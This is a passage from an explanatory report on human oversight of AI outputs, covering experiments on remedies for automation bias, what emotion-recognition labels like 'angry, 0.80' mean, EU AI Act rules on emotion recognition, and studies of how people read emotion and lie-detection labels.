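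appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed

A ratio above 1 means that people follow right advice more often than wrong advice. The ratio can rise even if people follow much less of the right advice. Someone who follows 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.5, while someone who follows only 30% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2.

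On the LSAT questions, the warning line was the only one of the three remedies that significantly improved the ratio, and both shares moved in the right direction. On the jar task it did not significantly improve the ratio, and it did not significantly raise accuracy on either task. Each participant answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning they see all the time.

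A reminder to verify an answer, unlike a warning about automation bias in a manual, prompts a specific action at the moment of decision. Reminders can change behaviour in some tasks, but there is little experimental support for relying on awareness of the bias alone, and such awareness did not protect the students in Skitka's flying task.

### More time, and arguments for both answers

Giving overseers more time may not be enough either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and the researchers asked them to research each question online for about 20 minutes, or 16 hours per person in total.

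Participants were right about 74% of the time and the AI 75%, so they could have done just as well by accepting all its answers. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. This is consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, generated by GPT-4, but it did not improve their accuracy.

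Most of these people were not experts in the subjects. An officer checking a bank account would probably make better use of 20 minutes, because it is clear what to look for and where.

In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-3.5 before answering four questions of the same kind. Half first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, but the difference was not significant. However, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the AI was wrong, and the researchers found no corresponding loss when it was right. Presenting both sides may therefore meet the standard for a good remedy. The evidence is tentative, because it comes from an exploratory analysis and each person saw only one question the AI had got wrong.

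Some participants found the right answer by getting the chatbot to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this may stop working as models become more consistent. Their experiments used two models from 2023, and current models are much stronger.

### Accountability

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An office could not expect the same benefit from holding officers accountable for the number of files they close, because that would give them a reason to accept flags without reading them. Officers would also need to answer for both wrongful refusals and missed frauds. If managers investigated only the missed frauds, officers would be safest refusing every flagged claimant.

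Paying people for good work has had mixed results. It helped in the maze experiments, where the higher bonus was 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent. Recchia and colleagues offered some participants a £6 bonus for questioning GPT-3.5 well, but the offer made no difference. The bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated their questions became more accurate, so participants had little idea how to earn it. Rewards and accountability probably work best if people already know how to check an output but have neglected to do it.

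Each remedy has costs and is likely to fail under certain conditions.

| Remedy | How it should work | Best evidence | Cost | Likely to fail if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Make an error quicker to find | People accepted fewer wrong exits in hard mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Designing explanations that expose errors | They show only supporting evidence or take too long to check |
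| Bias charts | Alert people to unfair advice | No clear benefit once chance is considered (Daish and colleagues) | A system that is harder to use | People cannot tell which outputs the bias has affected |
| Cognitive forcing | Make people think before accepting an output | People followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64% (*To Trust or to Think*) | More complexity and probably some lost right answers | The system is rarely wrong or people cannot judge the case themselves |
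| Arguments for both answers | Counter confirmation bias | People were more accurate when the AI was wrong (Recchia and colleagues) | Extra reading | The argument for the wrong answer is more convincing |
| Confidence scores | Direct checks to doubtful outputs | People with advice and scores beat both people and AI alone on beer reviews (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*) | Keeping scores in line with actual accuracy | The system is confident when it is wrong |
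| Practice with errors | Teach people where the system fails | No benefit, with accuracy falling from 67% to 63% (He and colleagues) | Staff time | Practice makes the system look worse than it is |
| Reminders to verify | Prompt a check at the moment of decision | Better use of advice on LSAT questions but not on the jar task (Bo and colleagues) | Very little | People stop noticing them or have no way to check |
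| Accountability | Make checking worth the effort | Fewer errors when people answered for accuracy or overall performance (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick) | Finding out which decisions were wrong | Managers reward speed or punish only one kind of error |

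## What a machine's emotion label does and does not say

No test can settle whether an emotion label such as "angry, 0.80" is correct in the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. The label's meaning depends on how the software produced it.

### From a voice or face to a label

Suppose a customer rings a call centre in the EU about a late refund, and "angry, 0.80" appears on the employee's screen. The software has measured features of the caller's voice, such as pitch, loudness and speed. Software for faces uses video. Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn’t Know I Looked Angry*, studied a tool built on a Microsoft emotion detector. It finds the face in a webcam picture, locates the main facial features and passes them to a model.

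The model learned from examples that people labelled. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti, 2026) explains that early researchers avoided the labelling problem by telling people which expression to pose. For spontaneous expressions, several people usually label each picture and the majority decides the label. In AffectNet, a widely used collection of face images, labellers agreed only about 60% of the time. A majority vote hides this disagreement, because a face that three of five people called angry gets the same label as one that all five called angry.

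The model then scores each category on a fixed list. The tool in Kaur and colleagues' study had eight: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise, contempt and neutral. It had none for being tired or absorbed in work, so it assigned those states to the other categories. One participant noticed that it recorded yawns as surprise, presumably because both involve an open mouth and raised eyebrows.

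### Four readings of the same label

An overseer could take "angry, 0.80" in four ways, each of which needs a different check.

| Reading | What the label would mean | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt emotion | The caller feels angry | Ask the caller |
| Displayed expression | The caller's voice is loud and sharp | Measure the sound |
| Observers' judgement | Most listeners would call the caller angry | Play the call to new listeners |
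| Model's confidence | The model strongly favours "angry" over its other categories | Compare many scores with known answers |

How a person looks to observers can easily conflict with what the person feels. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study received many "anger" labels. They explained that they were short and sat far from the screen, so they were always looking up at it, which could make them look angry. "Even my friends tell me I look angry when I'm working," they added, but they were not always angry. The labels were reasonable predictions of what observers would see, but often wrong about what the participant felt.

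An emotion model learns to reproduce the judgements of its labellers, who see a face or hear a voice but usually don't know what the person felt. The Microsoft detector's accuracy of about 87% therefore most likely measures how often its labels match those of people who looked at pictures. Even if a provider reports that figure honestly, a call centre could misread it as the share of callers whose feelings the software identifies correctly.

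### Why 0.80 does not mean "80% angry"

The score does not measure how angry a caller is. A mildly irritated caller with a clearly sharp tone might score 0.95, while a furious caller who speaks quietly might score 0.10.

The meaning of the score depends on how the provider built the system. Some models learn from a single label per example, and their score estimates how likely that label is. Others learn from the spread of labellers' answers, such as Kaur and colleagues' example of an expression labelled 75% fear and 25% anger. Their score may estimate the share of labellers who would choose each emotion. Cardia Neto and colleagues want models to describe a blend of emotions, because they think forcing a choice between anger and sadness is like calling a cyan object either green or blue. In their system, a score of 0.80 for anger would be the weight of anger in the blend.

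The score also depends on which emotions the provider lists. If a provider added "frustrated" to its list, a score of 0.80 for anger might split into 0.45 for anger and 0.35 for frustration for the same call (invented figures). An office that escalates every call scoring above 0.70 for anger would then not escalate this one.

Even if about 80 of every 100 outputs with a score of 0.80 are correct, "correct" means only that they match what the provider used as the ground truth. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that a high score is no evidence that the system has recovered what an emotion means to the person who has it. Some expressions are ambiguous, so labellers will still disagree to some extent however many of them a provider hires. A model can still give a high score to its label for such an expression.

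### Whether faces reveal emotions

The observers' judgement would be a good guide to feelings if people's faces reliably showed what they felt. Many psychologists have believed that they do, ever since studies in the 1960s found that people in different cultures interpreted certain facial expressions in similar ways. This view, called basic emotion theory, is that people scowl often enough when angry, and rarely enough at other times, for observers to infer anger from a scowl.

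The best-known challenge is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), in which five researchers with different specialisms reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. According to Child Emotion Lab's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019), they covered more than 1,000 published findings, including studies of infants, people in remote societies and people blind from birth. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary a great deal between cultures and situations, and the same expression can accompany different emotions or none. The researchers concluded that facial movements are not reliable or specific enough to diagnose an emotion.

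Reliability here means how often angry people scowl, and specificity means how far scowling is limited to angry people. Emotion software needs both, but specificity matters most for reading a label because the software infers the feeling from the scowl.

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined the results of earlier studies to measure how reliably six emotions occur with their predicted facial expressions. On average, people experiencing one of these emotions showed the full predicted expression about 13% of the time, or 23% if partial expressions counted. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. The paper concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

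*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), the strongest reply, uses the same numbers. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the combined effects reported in social and personality psychology. It also argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out relevant evidence, such as studies that followed the same person through several emotions, and that including it would have made the association larger.

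Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is large for psychology and would be very unlikely if faces had nothing to do with feelings. But it means that the intensity of one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other (0.30 squared), far too little for judging a single caller or employee. The reply is a good argument against the claim that expressions are meaningless, but it does not show that software can tell what one person feels from one expression.

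Defenders of basic emotion theory have also broadened the theory. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, in *Debate*, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and also look for signals in voice, gaze, posture, touch and the way an expression unfolds over time. Newer evidence gives this broader view some support. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan. It found that facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, and that the movements were fairly similar across cultures, though often different in intensity in Japan. It also found very large individual differences in what people felt. The videos were chosen to provoke emotion, which should make expressions clearer than they are in an office.

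Other evidence favours Barrett and colleagues. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, even actors trying to convey an emotion in a photograph did not all use one standard expression for it. Basic emotion theorists can explain such variation by social rules about showing feelings, efforts to control them, differences in facial muscles or measurement error. If they are correct, the link between emotion and expression is real but often hidden, and an overseer who sees only a label cannot tell what was hidden.

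### Fifteen people at their desks

Kaur and colleagues tested how closely labels matched feelings during ordinary work. They recruited 15 people at a large technology company, mostly in research roles, and ran the tool on their desktop computers for one day. About every 30 minutes, participants also wrote down how they felt. The researchers classed each diary entry, and the tool's output for the five minutes before it, as positive, neutral or negative, then compared the two. They had both kinds of data for 215 of the 331 entries.

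For 11 of the 15 people, "neutral" had the highest score all day, because people rarely show much emotion to a computer screen. So the researchers tried several ways of picking out weaker signals.

| How the researchers summarised the tool's output | Agreement with the diary |
|---|---|
| Strongest emotion | 35.4% |
| Unusual rises in an emotion | 36.3% |
| Unusual rises, adjusted for activity at the computer | 58.6% |

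The diary entries were spread fairly evenly across the three classes, so random guessing would have matched about a third of them. By that standard, the researchers could learn almost nothing from the face alone about whether a person felt good or bad.

The adjustment changed a negative or neutral reading to positive when someone was typing or clicking a lot and leaning towards the screen. Participants had said in interviews that they felt good when absorbed in a task, although the tool often gave them negative labels. The improvement therefore came from keyboard, mouse and posture data. The researchers tested the rule on the same people whose interviews had suggested it, so it would probably work less well for others. When they applied it to the strongest emotion, agreement fell to 30.2%.

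The tool also registered some sadness for at least 90% of the day in all nine women, but not in most of the six men. Kaur and colleagues relate this to known differences in how women and men express emotion. A bias in the detector could produce the same pattern, and nine women are too few to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a manager who compared raw sadness scores would wrongly conclude that the women were unhappier.

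The study is small and covers one day with few meetings in one workplace. A diary is also an imperfect record of feelings, because people forget, simplify or leave things out. When participants saw charts of the tool's data beside their diary entries the next day, they judged 85% of the 215 points accurate. The charts also showed their computer activity, and most participants had expected the tool to perform badly, which may explain the high rating despite the low agreement between labels and diaries. The study is good evidence that labels and self-reports can differ widely at work, but the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

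### A thousand calls

An accurate anger detector can still be wrong about most of the callers it flags. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 callers are angry, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of the angry callers and 90% of the others. It would flag 45 angry callers and 95 who are not angry.

| | Angry | Not angry | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as angry | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
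| All calls | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

share of flagged callers who are angry = 45 ÷ 140 = about 32%

On the general enquiries line, roughly two out of three flags are wrong, because the detector flags 90% of the few callers who are angry and 10% of the many who are not. On a complaints line where 300 of every 1,000 callers were angry, the same detector would flag 270 angry callers and 70 others, so about 79% of its flags would be right. An employee who moved from the complaints line to general enquiries would need to trust the same label much less.

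A confidence score can mislead for the same reason. Suppose the provider trained its model on recordings of which half were angry, and in those recordings a score of 0.80 was right 80% of the time, or four times for every one time it was wrong. If angry callers make up only 5% of real calls, there is one for every 19 others. Combining the two gives odds of 4 to 19:

4 ÷ (4 + 19) = about 17%

The same score, based on the same evidence in the caller's voice, now means a 17% chance of anger instead of 80%. The provider could correct for this if it knew how common anger was among each customer's callers.

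A flagged caller in the table is more than six times as likely to be angry as an average one, so flags would be a sensible way to choose which recordings a supervisor listens to, but a poor reason to note in a customer's file that the person was aggressive. If the 90% figures measure agreement with listeners, 32% is only the chance that listeners would call a flagged caller angry. Some of the callers they called angry would feel calm, and some unflagged callers would be angry without sounding it.

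### What the AI Act bans and allows

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*, gives examples such as happiness, anger, shame and amusement. Biometric data include facial expressions, body movements and typing patterns, according to the law firm Freshfields. Software that detects an obvious expression, such as a smile, falls outside the definition unless it uses the expression to infer an emotion, such as happiness.

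Lawmakers shared many of the scientific doubts about emotion recognition. The Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 44*) criticises these systems for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues judged the technology by the same three standards, and also by validity. In the preamble, lawmakers also object that such systems are intrusive and could lead to unfair treatment, especially where one side has power over the other, as at work or in education.

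The Act therefore bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Its wording, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, does not mention biometric data or intentions, but the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data and extend it to those that infer intentions. The table applies the guidelines as summarised by two law firms, in CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* and Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025).

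| Use | Banned? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by voice or webcam | Yes |
| An employer analyses candidates' emotions during recruitment | Yes |
| An employer uses AI to detect burnout or depression | Yes, because the medical exception is narrow |
| A call centre tracks its customers' emotions by voice | No |
| An online language course detects learners' emotions | No |
| Software infers emotions from written text | No, because text is not biometric data |

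A call centre that records its calls may analyse the customer's voice for anger, but running the same software on the employee's voice is illegal. It could instead analyse a transcript of what the employee said, which may reveal as much as the voice.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) explains that emotion recognition is still high-risk when it falls outside the ban. The duties on oversight, accuracy and documentation will therefore apply to it from December 2027. Deployers must also tell people that they are exposed to such a system, under the Act's transparency duties, which have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Callers are therefore already entitled to know that software is analysing their voice, but the employee who reads the label is not yet entitled to help in interpreting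 it.

Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, objects that lawmakers doubted the science in general but banned the technology only in very limited cases. Those limits could be defended on the grounds that the Act's ban also depends on unequal power, and a shopper can hang up more easily than an employee can refuse monitoring. This argument is weaker for public services, because someone claiming a benefit depends on the office at least as much as a student depends on a university. Yet voice analysis of claimants would normally be classed as high-risk rather than banned.

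### Why the law treats fatigue differently

The Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a camera system that detects tiredness in airline pilots or lorry drivers is not an emotion recognition system.

There is a practical case for distinguishing fatigue from anger. Researchers can keep volunteers awake for a known number of hours and test whether a detector identifies them as tired, or check whether drivers it flags react more slowly. Anger has no comparable independent measure. Fatigue is also directly linked to accidents, and the remedy, rest, is usually harmless to the person flagged.

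The boundary is less clear in individual cases. Langer and colleagues ask whether fatigue is purely physical, caused by lack of sleep, or a symptom of depression, and whether an employer could still detect it if depression were the cause. Under the Commission's guidelines, an employer may not use AI to infer depression, but a manager who sees fatigue alerts for the same driver every morning may still suspect it. The yawns in Kaur and colleagues' study show that whether a system is lawful can depend on the label it assigns. A system that labels a yawn as tiredness can be lawful at work, while one that labels it as surprise is inferring an emotion and normally is not.

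An overseer should take a fatigue alert to mean only that the driver may be unfit to drive now. Using it to judge the driver's mood or commitment would be making the inference that the law excludes.

### What a correct interpretation could be

Article 14 will require the provider to enable overseers to interpret an emotion label correctly, so the provider must first choose a meaning for the label that it can support with evidence. The easiest meaning to defend is how listeners judge the voice, because the provider can test this by playing calls to new listeners. The instructions could then explain that "angry" means most listeners would describe the voice as angry, and give the share of flagged calls that meet this definition at a typical customer's call centre.

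An emotion label that predicts what listeners would say about a voice is enough for some purposes. A call centre that passes difficult calls to experienced staff mainly needs to know how the caller sounds. But a benefits office that wants to find claimants in distress needs to know how they feel, and such a label could miss those who hide it. The provider has a commercial reason to be vague about the difference, since "detects anger" sells better than "predicts what listeners would say". If it describes its product only as a measure of how voices sound, it might argue that the product is not an emotion recognition system, though this argument would fail if customers were meant to infer emotions from the product.

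Whether an override counts as a mistake also depends on what the label is taken to mean. Suppose an overseer rejects the "anger" label for the participant who looked angry while working. The override is correct if the label is meant to describe what the person felt, and mistaken if it is meant to describe what observers would see. Nobody can calculate the overseer's hit rate until the provider or deployer has decided which meaning applies.

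Technical certification does not establish that an emotion label shows what a person feels. Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the emotion recognition model behind an art installation, in which a film changes with the viewer's expression, and improved it until it met an assessment catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They stress that this does not prove compliance with the AI Act, partly because the harmonised standards are incomplete. A model can also match its labels consistently and equally well for every group even if the labels are a poor guide to feelings.

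Inoshita would give the final say to the person who has the emotion. Inoshita argues from the limits of measurement and from a moral premise, that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative if the system cannot recover what it is said to measure. The statistical part concerns disagreement among labellers, so it does not by itself prove that people know their own feelings best. Inoshita adds that the person with the emotion knows context that labellers lack, which is plausible for a caller who knows how long the refund has taken.

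The employee could treat the label as a reason to ask the caller what is wrong, and believe the answer unless there is good evidence against it. This would work less well in a police interview, where people may have strong reasons to hide what they feel. But the label would be no easier to verify there, and a mistake could do the person much more harm.

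## Experiments and surveys on how people read emotion and deception labels

The most direct way to check an emotion label is to ask people how they feel, but this check is weaker if they have already seen the label. *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) found that people adjusted their accounts of their own emotions to fit what a sensor supposedly showed.

### Labels about oneself

The sensor measured how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweating. People sweat more when they are excited or anxious, so the same reading can fit a pleasant or an unpleasant state. In a study of 64 people, the researchers compared three ways of presenting the feedback: as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without interpretation.

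The wording significantly influenced the emotions that participants reported. They described how they had tested the system, but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. They were partly right, since people cannot observe their own skin conductance. But the researchers chose the word "stressed", and a high reading would have fitted "alert and engaged" just as well.

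The wording may have changed how people felt, or only what they reported. Someone who reads that they are stressed may start to worry, so a label with no basis could become accurate before anyone checks it. An employee who wants to check an "angry" label should therefore ask the caller an open question without mentioning the label. The finding may also help explain why people in Kaur and colleagues' office study judged most of the tool's data accurate, since they were looking at charts of the data as they judged it.

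### What people think emotion systems can see

People may defer to emotion labels because they expect too much of the software. Hollis and colleagues surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Many respondents expected such systems to measure their emotions objectively.

In 2019, Grill and Andalibi explored similar beliefs in long interviews with 13 American social media users, reported in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (2022). They asked each person to imagine that a platform was inferring emotions from their posts. Some assumed the inferences would be accurate because companies hold so much data about people. Others doubted this because people share only a small part of their lives online and often present an image of themselves. One pointed out that even humans, who depend on reading each other's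 emotions, often get them wrong.

The belief that more data guarantees accurate labels is the one most likely to mislead an overseer. Even with more data, the system would still predict how people look rather than measure what they feel. An employer would need to explain this directly, because a general warning that the system makes mistakes would not correct the belief.

Several interviewees found accurate inferences more disturbing than inaccurate ones. One worried that a trusted prediction of a feeling could become self-fulfilling. This person said that people can dismiss a system they think is inaccurate, but that problems begin when they don't know how a system works and believe it because clever people built it.

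Thirteen interviews, mostly with young and well-educated people, cannot show how common these beliefs are. Other research suggests they vary with the setting. Grill and Andalibi cite one study in which some people doubted their own view of their personality when an algorithm contradicted it, and another in which students questioned the accuracy of an emotion recognition system without being asked.

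### How a biased AI changed judgements of faces

People who label others' emotions can also adopt a system's errors. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. The faces were computer-made blends of sad and happy expressions, so the researchers knew the right answer. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants called 53% of the groups sadder, a bias of 3 percentage points.

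Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups as sadder, so the bias had grown to 15 points. The bias grew mainly because people's answers were inconsistent. When a picture gives few clues to which label people will choose, a model makes the fewest errors by predicting the more common label. The researchers tested this by training the model on two sets of artificial labels, each with a 3-point tilt towards "sadder". The model's bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it classified every group as sadder when they were otherwise random. Labellers often disagree in real emotion datasets, so products trained on them could amplify bias in the same way.

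The model was slightly more accurate than the people it had learned from (66% compared with 63%), but its errors were more one-sided. These figures imply that it mislabelled about half of the happier groups and only about a fifth of the sadder ones. Someone who knew only its overall accuracy would have had good reason to follow its labels.

Another 50 people first judged 150 groups alone and called 49.9% of them sadder. For each of 300 more groups, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs, which they did in 33% of disagreements. Their initial answers, given before they saw the AI's answer for that group, also shifted. In these answers, they called 51% of the first 50 of the 300 groups sadder, and 61% of the last 50.

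This is a problem for designs that ask overseers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Doing so prevents them from copying the AI's answer in that case, but they may already have learned its bias from earlier cases. It is also a problem for employers who look for faults by counting how often staff disagree with the system. As staff learn the system's bias, they would disagree with it less often, and the system would appear to be improving.

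If a provider retrained its model on the overseers' answers, the bias might grow again. Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it, from people to the AI and then to new people. They also did not test whether the shift lasted after people stopped using the AI.

### Calling the source human

Glickman and Sharot repeated the task with three more groups of 50 people, varying where the second opinion came from and how they described it. The human opinions came from people who had seen the original participants' answers before judging new faces. These people called 55% of the groups of faces sadder, so they had not amplified the bias as the AI had.

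| Real source | Described as | Changed their answer when it disagreed | First answers of "sadder", first 50 groups to last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | A person | 11.3% | No significant change |

Whether people changed an answer on the spot depended mostly on how the source was described. When they believed it was an AI, they changed their answer in about a third of disagreements, even if the source was really human. Their first answers also shifted gradually. This shift depended on both the description and the real source, and it was largest when an AI was described as an AI.

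In the experiments with physicians, cadets and the public, by contrast, it made little difference whether advice supposedly came from an AI or a person. The task may explain the difference. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants thought the AI was better than people at judging the faces, and averaging 12 faces in half a second seems more suited to a computer than a person. A call-centre employee who has listened to a whole conversation may have more confidence in their own opinion.

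People may also fail to notice the influence. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right, with help from several algorithms. One was always correct, and another overestimated the share by about 25 percentage points. Participants' own estimates became more accurate with the correct algorithm and more biased with the other, to a similar extent, but they reported that the correct one had influenced them more. An overseer who is supposed to remain aware of automation bias may therefore sincerely report very little of it.

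### Probabilities and coloured messages

Emotion software could show how uncertain it is by giving a probability for each emotion. Panda (2023) tested this in *Investigating the impact machine emotion classification uncertainty displays have on the human*. The 21 participants named the emotion in ten short stories written by a language model. Some saw a single label from a classifier, such as "sad", and others saw a probability for each emotion.

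People who saw the probabilities were more confident in their own answers, averaging 7.35 out of 10 compared with 6.59 for those who didn't. But both groups agreed with the classifier about 46% of the time. The stories had no independent right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. The evidence for the difference is weak, because the statistical test treated each person's ten answers as if they came from ten people. If the effect is real, a provider that adds probabilities to encourage caution might instead make overseers more certain of their decisions, without making them more likely to question the label.

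People may not mind wrong emotion labels very much in ordinary use. Huang, Huang and Ku (2017), in *Challenges in Providing Automatic Affective Feedback in Instant Messaging Applications*, had 20 people use an app on their own phones for two weeks that marked each incoming Facebook message with a colour for one of seven emotions. The app made some obvious mistakes, such as marking "We can leave at 230" as sad. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated the harm of wrong colours at 0.85 on average and the helpfulness of correct colours at 2.5.

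These ratings cover only the mistakes that people noticed. One participant said they would not read a message marked red because it might ruin their mood, and a person who skips a message can't find out that its colour was wrong. Similarly, a supervisor who listens only to calls flagged as angry would not find out about the angry callers the software missed. Another participant worried that people would come to rely on the app instead of working out each other's emotions, which resembles Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they no longer practise.

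### Explaining a label is not the same as verifying it

An explanation could help someone predict which label a system will give, do a task better with the system, or judge whether the label is true of the person. These are separate outcomes, and studies of facial expression software have measured the first two much better than the third.

Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, tested six kinds of explanation with 280 members of the public, 40 of whom saw no explanation. For each of 28 pictures of faces, participants said which emotion it showed and which emotion they expected the model to output. They did not see the actual output, which was wrong for half of the pictures.

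Three of the explanations used standard methods to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model. The other three showed the facial movements the model had detected, such as a raised inner brow or parted lips, in words, as a drawing or both. People who read the movements in words, with or without a drawing, predicted the model's answers better than people who saw no explanation. None of the six explanations made people significantly better at naming the emotion themselves.

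All three explanations based on facial movements also improved what Nahulanthran and colleagues call appropriate trust. Participants showed it when they expected the model to agree with them on a picture it got right, or to disagree with them on a picture it got wrong. Always expecting agreement would score 50%, so a higher score requires some sense of when the model fails, which an overseer needs in order to know which outputs to doubt.

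But the measure can count trust as appropriate even when a participant is wrong about both the face and the model. This would happen if the dataset and the model both labeled a picture as fear, while the participant saw surprise and expected the model to label it as surprise. The dataset's labels also came from annotators, not from the people in the pictures. Participants' own ratings of their trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the explanations.

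Explanations had a practical use in a smaller study from the same research group, *I think you need help! Here's why* (Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues, 2024). Twenty people steered a dot across a grid while avoiding obstacles and moving enemies. A camera recorded their faces, and the game offered a hint when they had looked mostly surprised, angry, afraid, sad or disgusted for two seconds. Half of the participants watched a five-minute video about which expressions triggered hints and could look up the facial movements behind each label during the game.

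These participants triggered an average of 2.76 hints per round, compared with 0.66 for the others. They also had fewer collisions (0.32 compared with 0.99) and trusted the system more. Their final scores were not significantly better, perhaps because avoiding enemies took extra moves, which used up the fuel that determined the score.

People had learned from the explanations which face to make. This gave them more control over the system but weakened the connection between the label and their feelings, since a calm player could frown to get a hint. If callers learned that a sharp tone would get them transferred to experienced staff, calm callers could use one too, and the software's anger labels would become a worse guide to who was angry.

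Neither study asked the people pictured what they felt, so neither can show whether explanations help anyone judge if a label is true of the person. If the explanation is "inner brow raised", an overseer can check the picture and may find that the software misread the face, which would be a good reason to reject the label. But if the brow is raised, the overseer still does not know whether the person is afraid, surprised or just looking up.

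### When the label is an accusation

Deception labels make a useful contrast with emotion labels because a statement usually either contains a lie or doesn't. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to each judge ten written statements about events such as a car accident or an operation. Half of the statements were deceptive. For example, the writer might have exaggerated to get more money from an insurer.

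Each statement came with a rating from a fictitious AI lie detector, which was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Participants knew the AI's accuracy and gave their own rating on the same scale. In the analysis, the scale runs from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true).

Loconte and colleagues found that people moved further from an accurate AI's rating when it was more confident, particularly when it rated someone as lying. The researchers had expected people to stay closer. The table shows how many points higher than the AI's rating people's final ratings were on average. The final ratings in brackets are approximations, calculated by adding this difference to the midpoint of the AI's ratings at each level of confidence.

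| AI's confidence that the statement was a lie | AI's rating (midpoint) | With the 89% AI | With the 54% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | 45 | 7.9 higher (53) | 5.8 higher (51) |
| Poorly confident | 35.5 | 11.6 higher (47) | 15.9 higher (51) |
| Moderately confident | 25.5 | 14.9 higher (40) | 21.0 higher (47) |
| Confident | 15.5 | 25.2 higher (41) | 27.2 higher (43) |
| Very confident | 5 | 26.4 higher (31) | 39.5 higher (45) |

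Loconte and colleagues interpret the growing distance between participants' ratings and the AI's as a rejection of confident accusations, which seems too strong given the final ratings. A very confident accusation is close to the end of the scale, so any moderate opinion is far from it. Someone who ignored the AI and rated every statement 50 would be 5 points from an indecisive accusation and 45 points from a very confident one. With the 89% AI, participants' ratings fell from about 53 to 31 as its confidence rose, so more confident accusations persuaded them more, although their ratings changed less than the AI's. With the 54% AI, their ratings fell only slightly, which was sensible because that AI was little better than chance.

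Participants relied too little on the accurate AI. The researchers measured performance as the chance of rating a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen deceptive one. This was 90% for the accurate AI alone and 76% for people using it. It was 54% for the weaker AI alone and 57% for people using it, which was not a significant difference. People using the accurate AI showed algorithm aversion, a term also used for other kinds of oversight, and their changes introduced more errors than they removed.

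Overconfidence may be one reason. People who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies tended to move further from its ratings, although studies have repeatedly found that most people detect lies little better than chance. People also generally assume that others are honest, and may be reluctant to accuse someone falsely. After the accurate AI gave a very confident verdict of "truthful", participants' average rating was about 80, or 30 points above the middle of the scale. After an equally confident verdict of lying, their average rating was only about 19 points below the middle.

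### When people follow a lie detector

Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024) in which some people automatically saw a lie-detection algorithm's predictions, others could choose whether to see them, and the rest received none. Without the algorithm's support, people were less willing to accuse someone of lying. Those who chose to see the predictions were more likely to follow an accusation by the algorithm than those who saw them automatically.

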